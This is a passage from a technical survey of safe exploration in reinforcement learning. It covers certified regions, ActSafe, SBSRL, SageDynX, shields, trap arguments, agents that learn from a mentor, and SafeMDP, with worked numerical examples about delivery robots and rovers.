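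Suppose the delivery robot crosses a wide hall while steering towards the centre line, and let the height be its distance x from the line in metres. Its model predicts that each step halves x. The robot has mostly driven near the line, so its error bound grows with distance and equals 0.5x². In the worst case the next distance is 0.5x + 0.5x², which is less than x whenever x is below 1. The robot can therefore certify the strip within 1 metre of the line. After collecting more data near the edge of that strip, it lowers the error bound to 0.25x², and the same calculation certifies everything within 2 metres.

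Safety here means staying inside the certified region, so the method needs no separate cost function. The designer must supply the Lyapunov function and an initial controller that works in some small region. Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, which never fell while a neural-network policy was learning to balance it. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) objects that the method assumes a simulator from which the agent can draw transitions at will, which rules out ordinary learning from experience.

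### Error bounds for continuous dynamics

With continuous states, the agent almost never visits the same state twice, so it has to infer the dynamics at one point from data at others. A common tool for this is the *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that fits a function to data. It gives a best estimate μ(z) and an uncertainty σ(z) at every state-action pair z. The uncertainty is small near the data and grows with distance from it.

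The set of plausible models then contains every function f that satisfies

|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β σ(z) for every z

The true dynamics stay in this set throughout learning, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the multiplier β is large enough. (Here δ is the chance of failure. Moldovan and Abbeel use the same letter for the chance of success.) Vignola and colleagues use

β = B + √(2(Γ + 1 + ln(k/δ)))

where k is the number of state variables, Γ measures how much the data could have revealed so far, and B is a bound on how complicated the true dynamics are. With B = 2, Γ = 10, k = 4 and δ = 0.05, β is about 7.5. Cutting the chance of failure tenfold raises it only to about 7.9. But the designer has to choose B before seeing the system, and raising B from 2 to 10 doubles the width of the bounds. If B is too small, the bounds may not contain the truth and the promised probability means nothing.

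### ActSafe

ActSafe, by As and colleagues, uses these bounds and works in episodes under a limit on expected total cost. They assume that the agent has the reward and cost functions and starts with a set of safe policies, perhaps from a simulator or demonstrations.

In theory, the safe set grows outwards from policies already in it. A new policy enters if it is close enough to an old one:

(highest plausible cost of the old policy) + (distance between the two) ≤ d

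If the cost limit is 25 and an old policy could cost up to 20, policies within a distance of 5 from it can be allowed. Once better data lower that upper bound to 15, policies within a distance of 10 can be allowed too.

The distance is an upper bound on how much extra cost the new policy's different actions could cause, either directly or by leading to different states. This bound is very cautious. For example, an episode might have 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step, noise with standard deviation 0.1, and smoothness constants of 1. If two policies differ by 0.01 in every action, their distance is about 1,000, though an episode's total cost can't exceed 100. To stay within a distance of 5, their actions can differ by only about 0.00005.

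ActSafe has two phases. In the first, it ignores the reward and picks the safe policy that should pass through the states where the model is least certain. In the second, it maximises reward over the set of safe policies, which the first phase has enlarged. As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is within the limit in every episode. They also prove that, after a finite first phase, the policy is nearly the best of those the safe set could have grown to include. The bound on the length of that phase grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the episode length multiplies the bound by 64 or more.

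The researchers say the theoretical version is difficult to implement, so their practical version drops the distance rule and searches directly for policies whose highest plausible cost is within the limit. They tested it on a simulated pendulum and on a cart that balances a pole. Over ten episodes, ActSafe incurred no cost. A version that relied on the best estimate of the dynamics and ignored the error bounds was unsafe, as was a method that explored without constraints. However, ActSafe ended with a lower return than either on the pendulum task.

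Another version of ActSafe uses camera images to control Safety Gym's point robot and replaces the Gaussian process with several neural networks, whose disagreement measures uncertainty. It violated the limit much less than its competitors, including CPO, and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, an earlier method from the same group. On three harder tasks, where the robot got no reward for partial progress, ActSafe did far better than an agent that only pursued reward, and exceeded the limit once.

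In these camera tests, every method began with a warm-up of 200,000 steps, less than 5% of all the data, during which violations did not count. As and colleagues argue that safety is impractical with randomly initialised networks and no other knowledge, and they compare the warm-up to collecting data under supervision. A company training a real robot would still need another way to make those steps safe.

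### Checking a finite sample of models

The hardest step in ActSafe is finding the worst plausible model, since there are infinitely many. Vignola and colleagues point out that earlier methods of this kind approximate the search with heuristics and thereby lose their theoretical guarantees. Their own method, Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL), draws N models at random before learning starts, and requires every policy to satisfy

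J_C(π, fᵢ) ≤ d − Δ for each sampled model fᵢ

If N is large enough, at least one sample is probably within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. The policy has to meet the stricter limit under every sample, so there is no need to identify the close one. The margin Δ covers the difference between that sample and the true dynamics, so the policy is probably safe under the true dynamics too. As data arrive, the method pulls each sample inside the current error bounds. If the bounds are right, this can only bring the sample closer to the true dynamics.

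The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, since both the error bounds and the sampling can fail. Vignola and colleagues stress that the guarantee covers only expected cost, so individual runs may still exceed the limit.

The number of samples it requires can be enormous. If each sample has a probability p of being close enough, the condition is

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p), with p = exp(−k(B²/2 + φ))

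where φ grows as ζ shrinks. With δ = 0.05, B = 2 and φ = 1, one state variable requires 59 samples, two require about 1,200 and four about 490,000. Allowing a larger ζ would reduce N but increase the margin, which is

Δ = ζ √k T² C/σ

for episodes of T steps, a maximum cost of C per step and noise of standard deviation σ. With T = 100, k = 4, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, a margin of 1 requires ζ to be 0.000005.

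Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their Gaussian-process experiments and observed that far fewer samples than the theory requires were enough in practice. Over five training runs each on the pendulum and the cart, SBSRL never exceeded the limit, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it on both tasks. Their main graphs use a quicker sampling procedure that the proof doesn't cover, but the procedure from the proof also caused no violations and earned a similar return. These results support checking several models, but they provide little evidence about the proof because the experiments did not verify its conditions.

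SBSRL also has no separate exploration phase. It maximises the expected return from the start, but the total uncertainty of the states each policy visits must reach a set minimum. If the most rewarding policy already meets this minimum, the requirement has no effect. Learning ends when no safe policy meets it, since the agent can then predict the results of all its safe policies well. On the pendulum task, SBSRL reached good policies sooner than versions of ActSafe that spent their first three or five episodes only exploring.

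A neural-network version of the method also drove a real remote-controlled race car around a pile of tyres to a goal. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, with a limit of 15 that permitted light contact. Before learning online, the method trained on 25,000 recorded transitions from a safe but suboptimal policy, or about seven minutes of driving at the car's 60 control steps per second. Over 75 further episodes, repeated three times, the car earned more reward than the starting policy, and its average cost stayed within the limit. A version that used only the average prediction had higher costs.

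This version uses five networks and learns to predict both reward and cost from experience. Vignola and colleagues describe it as a heuristic that the guarantees do not cover. On five simulated tasks, with 25 runs of each, it also stayed within the limit in every episode. In a separate test that varied the number of networks, larger ensembles stayed further below the limit and earned slightly less reward.

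### Learning without resets

ActSafe and SBSRL both learn in episodes, so someone has to return the car to its starting position after each one. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that must learn in a single uninterrupted run. The designer gives the agent the reward and a set of permitted states and actions, such as the inside of a race track. This constraint is stricter than a limit on expected cost, because every state the agent visits must be permitted.

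The agent begins in a region where a known controller can keep it indefinitely. Under every plausible model, each plan must stay within the permitted states and return to that safe region. Under at least one plausible model, the plan must also reach a place where the dynamics are still uncertain. The agent may miss that place because its model is wrong, but it can learn from the miss too. For example, a drone that aims for a windy corner can measure the wind there if it arrives, and if it ends up somewhere else, the deviation shows that it misjudged the air along the way.

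Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never leaves the permitted states and finishes exploring in finite time. The time bound can be very long because errors may compound along a plan. For example, if each step adds an error of 1 millimetre and can magnify the existing error by 10%, the total can reach 1.16 metres after 50 steps, whereas it never exceeds 1 centimetre if each step shrinks the existing error by 10%.

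The full algorithm, SageDynX, explores only until the best return under the most favourable plausible model is close to a return it can guarantee. It replans as soon as it has a useful measurement. The agent always has a plan for getting back but rarely has to carry it out.

The researchers tested SageDynX in simulation on a drone that traced a heart shape and on a racing car, with ten random seeds for each. They measured each agent's accumulated deviation from an agent that knew the dynamics exactly, and compared SageDynX with two alternatives. One never learned, and the other explored first (for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car) and then pursued the task. SageDynX's deviation was about a tenth of either alternative's. Much of the deviation that safe exploration caused in the second alternative came from learning about places that the task never required. Planning each control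 sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds on a laptop-class processor with a graphics card.

### Shields and safety layers

A safety filter, which checks each action the agent proposes, takes a different approach and leaves the learning algorithm alone.

Alshiekh and colleagues build safety filters from formal specifications in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). The designer writes a rule in temporal logic, a language for statements about what must always or never happen, and supplies a simplified model of the environment. A program uses the rule and the model to compute a *shield*, which blocks every action that could lead to a violation.

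Suppose a faster delivery robot approaches the stairs. It can change its speed by at most 1 square per step, and it falls if its distance from the edge reaches zero. To build a shield, the program first marks the states in which the robot has fallen. It then marks every state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. For example, a robot 3 squares from the edge at speed 3 cannot avoid falling, because even with the hardest braking it moves 2 squares and then 1 more.

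If the robot is 6 squares from the edge at speed 3 and proposes to keep its speed, it would end up in that state, so the shield slows it to speed 2 instead. The robot is then 4 squares from the edge and can stop after moving 1 more square.

The shield needs a model of which next states are possible, but not of how probable they are. If the model is correct, the shield's guarantee covers every run. But if the brakes have any chance of failing, a rule that forbids all falls must block every action that would lead to a fall if they failed, which may keep the robot away from that part of the building. If the designer leaves brake failure out of the model, the shield will allow actions that can lead to a fall.

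*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal et al., 2018) requires much less knowledge. Its safety layer uses a signal that the agent can observe, such as a temperature or a distance, and a limit on that signal. A network learns from recorded data how each action changes the signal over one step. The predicted next value is c + ga, where c is the current signal, a is the action and g is the learned effect. The layer then makes the smallest change to the action that keeps the prediction within the limit.

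If c = 0.8, g = 0.5 and the limit is 1, a proposed action of 1 gives a prediction of 1.3. The layer reduces the action to 0.4, which lowers the prediction to 1. With several action variables and at most one active limit, the correction has a simple formula, so the layer adds little computation. Dalal and colleagues report no constraint violations with it in simulated physical tasks.

Checking only the next step can reveal danger too late. If the robot is 6 squares from the edge at speed 3 and keeps its speed, its next step leaves it 3 squares away. It hasn't fallen yet, so a one-step check on distance allows the action, even though the robot can no longer avoid falling. The designer would have to choose a signal that takes speed into account or set the limit far enough from the edge.

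Filters are convenient because they work with any learning algorithm. But As and colleagues warn that filters can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration, and Prajapat and colleagues add that the original algorithm usually loses its guarantee of finding a good policy. In the example of the long route with two lanes, a filter that blocks the stairs until it has enough data on the stone doesn't make the robot collect those data. If the robot prefers the carpet, it stays safe but never finds the better route.

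### What the guarantees assume

The methods differ in what they promise and in what the designer has to provide.

| Method | Reward and cost | What it guarantees | With what probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | A belief about rewards; no cost function | The agent can get home after a recall | At least δ, given a correct belief |
| DOPE | Cost function, with a limit | Expected cost within the limit in every episode | High |
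| Berkenkamp and colleagues | No separate cost function | The state stays in a certified region | High |
| ActSafe | Both given | Expected cost within the limit in every episode | At least 1 − δ |
| SBSRL with Gaussian processes | Both given | Expected cost within the limit in every episode | At least 1 − 2δ |
| SBSRL with neural networks | Both learned | Nothing | None |
| SageDynX | Reward and permitted states given | Every state is permitted | At least 1 − δ |
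| Shield | Formal rule given | No run breaks the rule | Certain if the model is correct |
| Safety layer | Signal observed, limit given | The predicted signal stays within the limit | Depends on the predictions |

The safe starting policy affects which policies the agent can find. Vignola and colleagues and Prajapat and colleagues both prove near-optimality only among policies that the agent can reach from its starting policy through a continuous series of safe ones. Suppose a robot approaching a gap in the floor can stop safely at low speed and jump the gap at high speed, but falls in at any speed between. If it starts slowly and raises its speed gradually, it will never discover the jump.

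All the methods for continuous problems also assume that the dynamics are smooth, so that similar actions in similar states have similar results. This lets the agent predict what will happen in places it has not visited. A patch of oil on the stone floor violates the assumption, and the agent could not discover it by driving only on the clean part.

The error bounds must be *calibrated*, meaning that they contain the truth as often as stated. For Gaussian processes, a theorem guarantees this if B is correct and the assumptions about noise hold. ActSafe and SBSRL assume normally distributed noise, while SageDynX assumes noise with a known maximum, which Prajapat and colleagues concede may be conservative. Neural networks have no such theorem. Users can check their calibration against recorded data, but only for conditions like those in the recordings.

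Finally, the guarantees require the agent to observe the full state. The camera version of ActSafe drops this requirement, so the proof no longer applies. The race car had delays in both its measurements and its controls, so Vignola and colleagues gave it the last five measurements and its recent commands to supply information missing from a single reading. These extra inputs made the problem too large for Gaussian processes to handle easily, so the real car used neural networks and had no safety guarantee.

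## Why safe exploration needs prior knowledge

Every method that keeps an agent safe while it explores unknown dynamics relies on prior knowledge from the designer, such as a safe starting policy or a bound on how quickly the dynamics vary from place to place. Better algorithms may need less of this knowledge, but every algorithm needs some.

### The two doors

Suppose a robot stands in front of two doors. In building A, the left door opens onto a shaft that the robot can never leave and where it earns nothing. The right door opens onto a corridor where it earns 1 point per step forever. In building B, the doors are the other way round. The argument has four premises:

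- The two buildings look the same until the robot opens a door.
- The robot has to open one of the doors.
- It cannot undo its choice.
- Nobody has given it any information about which building it is in.

Let p be the probability that the robot opens the left door. The robot can't tell the buildings apart, so p is the same in both. It enters the shaft with probability p in building A and 1 − p in building B. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is one half or more. If the robot tosses a coin, the probability is one half in each building, and any other value of p makes it higher in one of them.

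More computing power would not help, because the robot has no data to work on. A cost function would not help either, because even if it assigns a cost of 1 to the bottom of the shaft, the robot still has no information about which door leads there.

The bottom of the shaft is a *trap*, a state from which no later behaviour can recover acceptable performance. Over T steps, a robot in the shaft earns T points less than one in the corridor. Any algorithm therefore has an expected regret of at least T/2 in one of the buildings, so it loses at least half a point per step on average, however long it runs. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of environments to show that no algorithm can learn well in both. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

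### Dropping a premise

If the robot is allowed to wait, it can stand in front of the doors forever and never enter the shaft. It then earns no reward, so its regret is T in both buildings. Waiting keeps the robot safe, but the robot learns nothing unless something informative happens while it waits.

A warning sign, such as a draught under the door to the shaft, helps the robot only if it already knows that a draught means a shaft. If a draught could equally well mean a corridor, the robot again cannot tell the two possibilities apart. On the polished stone floors, the delivery robot learned from harmless slips on the long route that the stairs were dangerous, but only because it already knew that all the stone was equally slippery.

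Bıyık and colleagues assume that similar states and actions have similar results, which lets an agent predict danger before it acts. Suppose a drone 2 metres from a wall takes an action that leaves it 1.8 metres away, and the designer knows that the same action from two positions d metres apart has results at most 1.5d apart. If the drone takes that action from 1.6 metres, it must end up within 0.6 metres of the earlier result, or between 1.2 and 2.4 metres from the wall. If it already knows that every position beyond 1 metre is safe, it can be certain that the action is safe. Without such assumptions, they note, the agent could not safely take even its first action.

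A prior over environments also helps by lowering the average risk, but it doesn't improve the worst case. If the robot knows that 90% of buildings are like A, it opens the right-hand door and enters a shaft in 10% of buildings. In building B, it still enters the shaft every time.

Finally, a helper who knows the building could supply the knowledge the robot lacks by answering its questions, taking over the controls or blocking dangerous actions.

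### 299 trips without a fall

Most dangers are less clear-cut than the shaft. A trip past the stairs usually ends well, so the delivery robot could try to measure the risk by making trips. Suppose the company wants to be 95% confident that the chance of a fall on the short route is at most 1% per trip, and that it has no other evidence. If the true chance were 1%, the robot would complete n trips without a fall with probability 0.99ⁿ. For this to be at most 5%, the company needs

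n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

so the robot has to make 299 trips without a fall.

The true chance of a fall is 3.94% per trip, so the robot would fall about 12 times in 299 trips on average. Its chance of passing the test is about 6 in a million.

The company could stop at the first fall, which happens after about 25 trips on average. But one fall in 25 trips proves little, because even if the risk were exactly 1% per trip, the robot would fall at least once in 25 trips 22% of the time. A good route can also fail the test, since a robot with a true risk of 0.1% per trip would fall at least once in 299 trips about 26% of the time.

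Stricter requirements need longer tests. The number of trips needed is roughly 3 divided by the permitted risk, or about 3,000 trips for a risk of one in a thousand and 3 million for one in a million. When a fall could kill somebody, the company will want a very low limit, and the robot must then take an unknown risk many times to show that the risk is below it. The robot can avoid these trials if there is evidence from somewhere safer, such as the slips on the long route.

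### Assuming that every mistake is recoverable

Most reinforcement learning theory avoids the two-door argument by assuming ergodicity, which means that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Under this assumption, the robot can climb out of the shaft. If climbing back takes 100 steps, the robot loses 100 points once, which is an average of 0.0001 points per step over a million steps, so it can try both doors with little effect on its average reward.

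Resets have the same effect, because in episodic learning the robot returns to the doors at the start of each episode, as it would in a simulator. Kosoy points out that some researchers instead measure regret in each episode against the best the agent could still do after its earlier mistakes. By that standard, a robot at the bottom of the shaft has zero regret, since no action available there would earn more reward.

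Algorithms that rely on these assumptions may do badly when traps exist. Kosoy notes that methods with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter. For example, if an epsilon-greedy agent has a 5% chance of taking the action that leads to a trap each time it visits a state, it has a 0.6% chance of avoiding the trap through 100 visits.

Sometimes a person can fix a mistake that the agent cannot. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that pushes an object off a table and then cannot reach it. The agent learns to detect and avoid such states, and asks for help if it enters one, so nobody has to watch it constantly. This works if somebody can put the object back, but not if the object has smashed.

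### Agents that try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) argue in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that ergodicity, the assumption that every mistake is recoverable, is a more dangerous simplification than most. An algorithm designed for normally distributed noise often does only slightly worse with real noise, but one designed for recoverable mistakes may fail catastrophically.

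Their main result concerns agents that can learn in any *computable* environment, meaning one whose probabilities a computer could calculate to any desired accuracy. This very broad class includes environments that change over time and never repeat a state. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, its expected future reward approaches the best available from its current situation, with probability 1. An agent in a trap can still meet this standard, because it only has to do as well as is possible from there. That makes the result more surprising than the failure of low regret in the two-door problem, where the agent's first mistake counts against it.

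Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", or course of action whose value approaches the maximum. They then prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, "incapacitated". The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the agent has tried a dangerous manoeuvre ten times and never tries it again, although it keeps getting the chance.
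2. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, except that an eleventh attempt would bring the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent must approach the best possible performance in that environment too, so it cannot ignore the eleventh attempt indefinitely.
4. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts, so the agent repeats the manoeuvre infinitely often.
5. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, it survives 1,000 attempts with probability 37% and 10,000 attempts with probability 0.005%. In the long run, its chance of survival is zero.

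The assumption about heaven matters in step 3 because an agent already earning nearly the maximum reward could ignore the possibility of something better. A similar result holds for agents that approach the optimum only on average over time.

The theorem gives no date for the destruction, which could be extremely far off. It also counts an agent as incapacitated if the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to destroy itself with some fixed minimum chance of success. Cohen and colleagues concede that "incapacitated" does not suit a chess program. It doesn't suit a delivery robot behind a locked gate either, since the robot can still do its job.

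The simplest response is to drop the requirement that an agent be optimal in every computable environment. An agent that uses a prior to weigh the possibilities can decide that further exploration is not worth the reward it would give up. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of one half to the date never coming, and its discount factor is 0.9. At the start, trying the uncertain action once raises the agent's expected average reward from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it tries again at step 100 and still gets 0, the probability that the date will ever come drops to 1 in 103. Another attempt would then lower the expected average to at most 0.455, so the agent stops exploring. It may never get the higher reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable behaviour.

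### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. Mentee has a prior over possible environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. When it isn't exploring, it maximises expected reward under its current beliefs.

The probability β that Mentee defers to the mentor depends on how much it expects to learn:

β = Σ [1/(m²(m + 1))] × min(1, η V(m, k)/m)

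The sum runs over every whole number m ≥ 1 and every k from 0 to m − 1. V(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps under the mentor's control, and η is a constant that the designer chooses. Information here means the change in Mentee's beliefs about the environment and the mentor. The weights in square brackets add up to 1, so β cannot exceed 1. The terms for past steps help keep β from falling after the mentor takes over, so that the mentor has a chance to finish a manoeuvre of many steps.

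Mentee's priors contain a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, β falls to zero and Mentee's expected future reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among those Mentee considers. The mentor can be far from expert, and Mentee may surpass it, but people have to trust the mentor not to cause the disasters they fear.

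The guarantee provides less safety than it may appear to. Mentee compares its prospects with the mentor's from its current position, so if it enters a trap, the mentor's prospects from there are just as poor. Cohen and colleagues state that Mentee's exploration is safe but that the agent as a whole has no safety guarantee, because it could still generalise badly and destroy itself while pursuing reward.

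An approximate version of Mentee ran in a 10-by-10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Assuming a mentor who already knows every trap is generous, though, and the experiment did not test Mentee with a mentor who makes mistakes.

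### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy measures the agent against the best policy from the first step, so falling into a trap counts against it. The agent has finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. Each hypothesis pairs one possible version of the dynamics with one possible policy of a human or other advisor.

At the start of each interval, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, then tries to follow the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the agent acts. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act for that step and learns from what the advisor does.

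In the two-door problem, the advisor opens the right door in building A and the left door in building B. Neither door passes the check, so the agent delegates. The advisor opens the right door, so the agent rules out building B.

Kosoy requires two things of the advisor in every state:

- it never takes an action that destroys long-term value;
- it takes an action that is best in the long run with a probability greater than some fixed ε.

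An advisor can meet both conditions and still perform badly, so always delegating is not a good strategy. For example, if every action is safe, an advisor that picks actions at random meets both conditions.

Let H = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many future steps count in the agent's objective. Kosoy proves that total regret grows no faster than about H^(3/4) and the number of delegations no faster than about H^(1/4). If H becomes 16 times as large, the bound on average regret per step halves and the bound on delegations doubles. The agent is still not perfectly safe, because it discards unlikely hypotheses and may occasionally discard the true one. The regret bound also grows roughly as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so ten times as many hypotheses make it about 32 times as large, and a real building would require a very large number of them.

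### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

The agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use a list of possible worlds. At each step, it either acts on its own or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. It never observes the chance of catastrophe. Its goal is to avoid catastrophe over all T steps with nearly the same probability as the mentor.

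Access to a mentor's help does not by itself make an agent safe. In the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps is provably almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run, even if the mentor never would. Suppose the agent faces a million situations, spread evenly over 10,000 types, and the right action for one type reveals nothing about the others. Each wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, it has to guess for at least 9,000 types, and so makes about 450,000 mistakes. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

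The agent must therefore be able to apply the mentor's answers to other situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell make two main assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, such as rules of the form "brake if the distance is below some threshold". The exact condition on the class depends on how freely the situations can vary. The second is that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If two situations are a distance r apart, using the mentor's action from one in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most Lr, where L is a constant.

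One algorithm uses a standard learning method to predict what a mentor would do. It then finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor took that action. If that situation is close enough to the current one, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also asks at random times to improve its predictions. Good predictions keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the harm each mistake can do.

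As the number of steps T grows, the gap in safety between the agent and the mentor shrinks to zero, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor. That share can take a very long time to shrink. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the share falls roughly as T^(−1/(4n + 2)). Halving the bound takes 64 times as many steps when n is 1 and about 4 trillion times as many when n is 10.

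In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the approach to agents that must also earn reward, in a single run with no resets and infinitely many possible states. The agent's average reward approaches what the mentor would earn from the same starting state, so the comparison counts any reward the agent loses by falling into a trap, even if the mentor could do no better from there.

The mentor must be available whenever the agent asks, and the guarantee is only that the agent will become about as safe as the mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if nobody can supply a mentor who is almost always safe.

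The agent must also recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut acknowledges that the theory unrealistically assumes perfect measurements of similarity. He also describes experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent had always found a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it. They then let the agent ask for help. Asking with a fixed probability at every step was one of the two best methods, and several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better. Random asking worked because running past the coin before getting help did no harm.

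### When nobody can help

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option to do nothing. At each step, the agent observes a situation and either follows a policy it has already learned or abstains. If it abstains, it receives a reward of 0 and learns nothing about the reward it would have received by acting. If it acts, its average reward is at most 1 but has no lower limit.

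The agent knows how far each situation is from familiar ones, where acting earns a positive reward. The reward can change by at most L per unit of distance, so acting at a distance d can lose at most Ld on average. This limit provides the warning that is missing in the example of the two doors. The algorithm explores only within a set radius of familiar situations. It divides this area into small regions and stops exploring any region where the evidence shows that acting does harm. The radius is larger for longer runs because the agent can tolerate larger losses in them.

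Liaw and Plaut prove that average regret per step goes to zero if the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The guarantee weakens exponentially as the number of variables needed to describe each situation grows, so it is most useful when there are few.

The agent also provably has to be cautious from the first step. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough to make the average distance infinite, an agent that always acts on its first step can have infinite expected regret.

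Caution fails if every situation is far from familiar ground. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps, every situation is at a distance of 1,000 from familiar ground, and L = 1. Acting might earn 1 point every time or lose 999 points every time, and the agent can find out which only by acting. If it acts even once, it loses at least 999 points in the bad case, but if it never acts, it forgoes 1,000 points in the good case.

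## What it means for a cost to be known

In the versions of ActSafe and SBSRL that come with guarantees, the agent never has to try an action to learn whether the result would count as harm. The designer gives it a cost function that it can apply to any state it can imagine. Many other methods also treat the cost as known but mean something weaker by it. An agent can have access to a cost in three forms:

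- as a *rule*, which it can evaluate before it acts;
- as a *signal*, which it receives only after it acts;
- as a *judgement*, which exists only in the minds of people who see what it does.

For the delivery robot, a map that marks the foot of the stairs as forbidden is a rule, and a tilt sensor that reports a fall provides a signal. People in the building may also make the judgement that the robot is alarming when it comes up fast behind them, although none of them could say exactly how fast or how close is too much.

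### What each form allows

Counting only the next state, the expected cost of an action a in state s is

Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) c(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ and c(s′) is the cost of being there. If the agent has c as a rule, its uncertainty about safety comes only from P. An agent that also knew the dynamics exactly could work out the cost of every policy in advance and stay within the limit from the first episode, provided that some policy does.

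The most popular algorithms receive the cost as a signal. In Safety Gym, the simulator returns the cost of each step with the next observation. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) describes this as the usual arrangement in reinforcement learning, whereas planning methods assume that the cost function itself is known.

Suppose a floor has 100 squares, five of them with weak boards, and the robot knows exactly where each move will take it. If it has a map of the weak boards, it can avoid all five. If it gets only a signal when it steps on a weak board, and has no reason to think that neighbouring squares are alike, it can't identify a weak board without stepping on it. After trying 50 squares at random, it will have stepped on 2.5 weak boards on average and still won't know which of the other 50 are sound. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) make the same point more generally in *Safe Exploration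 for Interactive Machine Learning*, where they say that unless safety varies in some regular way, an agent cannot infer that a decision is safe without trying it.

A cost that exists only as a judgement is harder still to use. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, give the example of a self-driving car. The reward can simply be the time the car takes to arrive, but a cost function would have to cover every aggressive lane change and risky overtake, and people disagree about which those are. In their method, an evaluator labels the car's behaviour between rounds of training, so a risky overtake gets its label only after the car has made it. In simulation, their untrained agents drove so badly that the evaluator would have labelled any long stretch unsafe, and therefore had to judge single steps.

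Chirra and colleagues assume that the designer at least knows the cost limit. Low and Kumar drop that assumption too, and their method learns only from labels that mark a stretch of behaviour as safe or unsafe. People can also give their judgement before the agent acts, as the mentors and advisors in the previous section do.

### SafeMDP

SafeMDP, which Turchetta and colleagues introduced in 2016, reverses the assumptions of ActSafe and SBSRL. Like the Mars rover of Murali and colleagues, its agent knows where every action leads but not which states are safe. In each state s, it can take a noisy measurement of a safety value r(s), which must be at least h in every state it visits.

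The agent does not have to step on every weak board, because SafeMDP assumes that safety changes smoothly. If two states are a distance d apart, their safety values differ by at most Ld, where L is a constant that the designer supplies. After each measurement, the agent works out which states must be safe:

Sₜ = {s : lₜ(s′) − L d(s, s′) ≥ h for some s′ in Ŝₜ₋₁}

Here Ŝₜ₋₁ is the set of states that the agent was free to visit before this update, and lₜ(s′) is the lowest plausible safety value at s′, estimated with a Gaussian process. The agent takes this value for a state s′ in Ŝₜ₋₁, subtracts the most that safety could drop between s′ and the new state, and checks that the result still meets the threshold.

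A state in Sₜ joins the new set Ŝₜ only if the agent can reach it in one step from Ŝₜ₋₁ and return to Ŝₜ₋₁ through states in Sₜ.

Suppose a rover stands in square 0 of a line of squares 1 metre apart. The ground must have a firmness of at least 10, and firmness changes by at most 2 per metre.

| Square where the rover measures | Lowest plausible firmness | Guaranteed one square further on | Guaranteed two squares further on | Squares it certifies |
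| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 12.4 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 3 |
| 3 | 11 | 9 | 7 | None |

The rover certifies squares 1, 2 and 3 before visiting them. It adds square 2 one update after square 1 because of the one-step condition. It has to stop at square 3. If the highest plausible firmness there is 11.8, measuring that square again won't help, since even a firmness of 11.8 would guarantee only 9.8 in square 4. The rover will therefore never learn whether square 4 is firm.

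When SafeMDP chooses where to measure next, it considers only states where a favourable result could certify more states as safe. It picks the most uncertain of these and takes the shortest safe path there.

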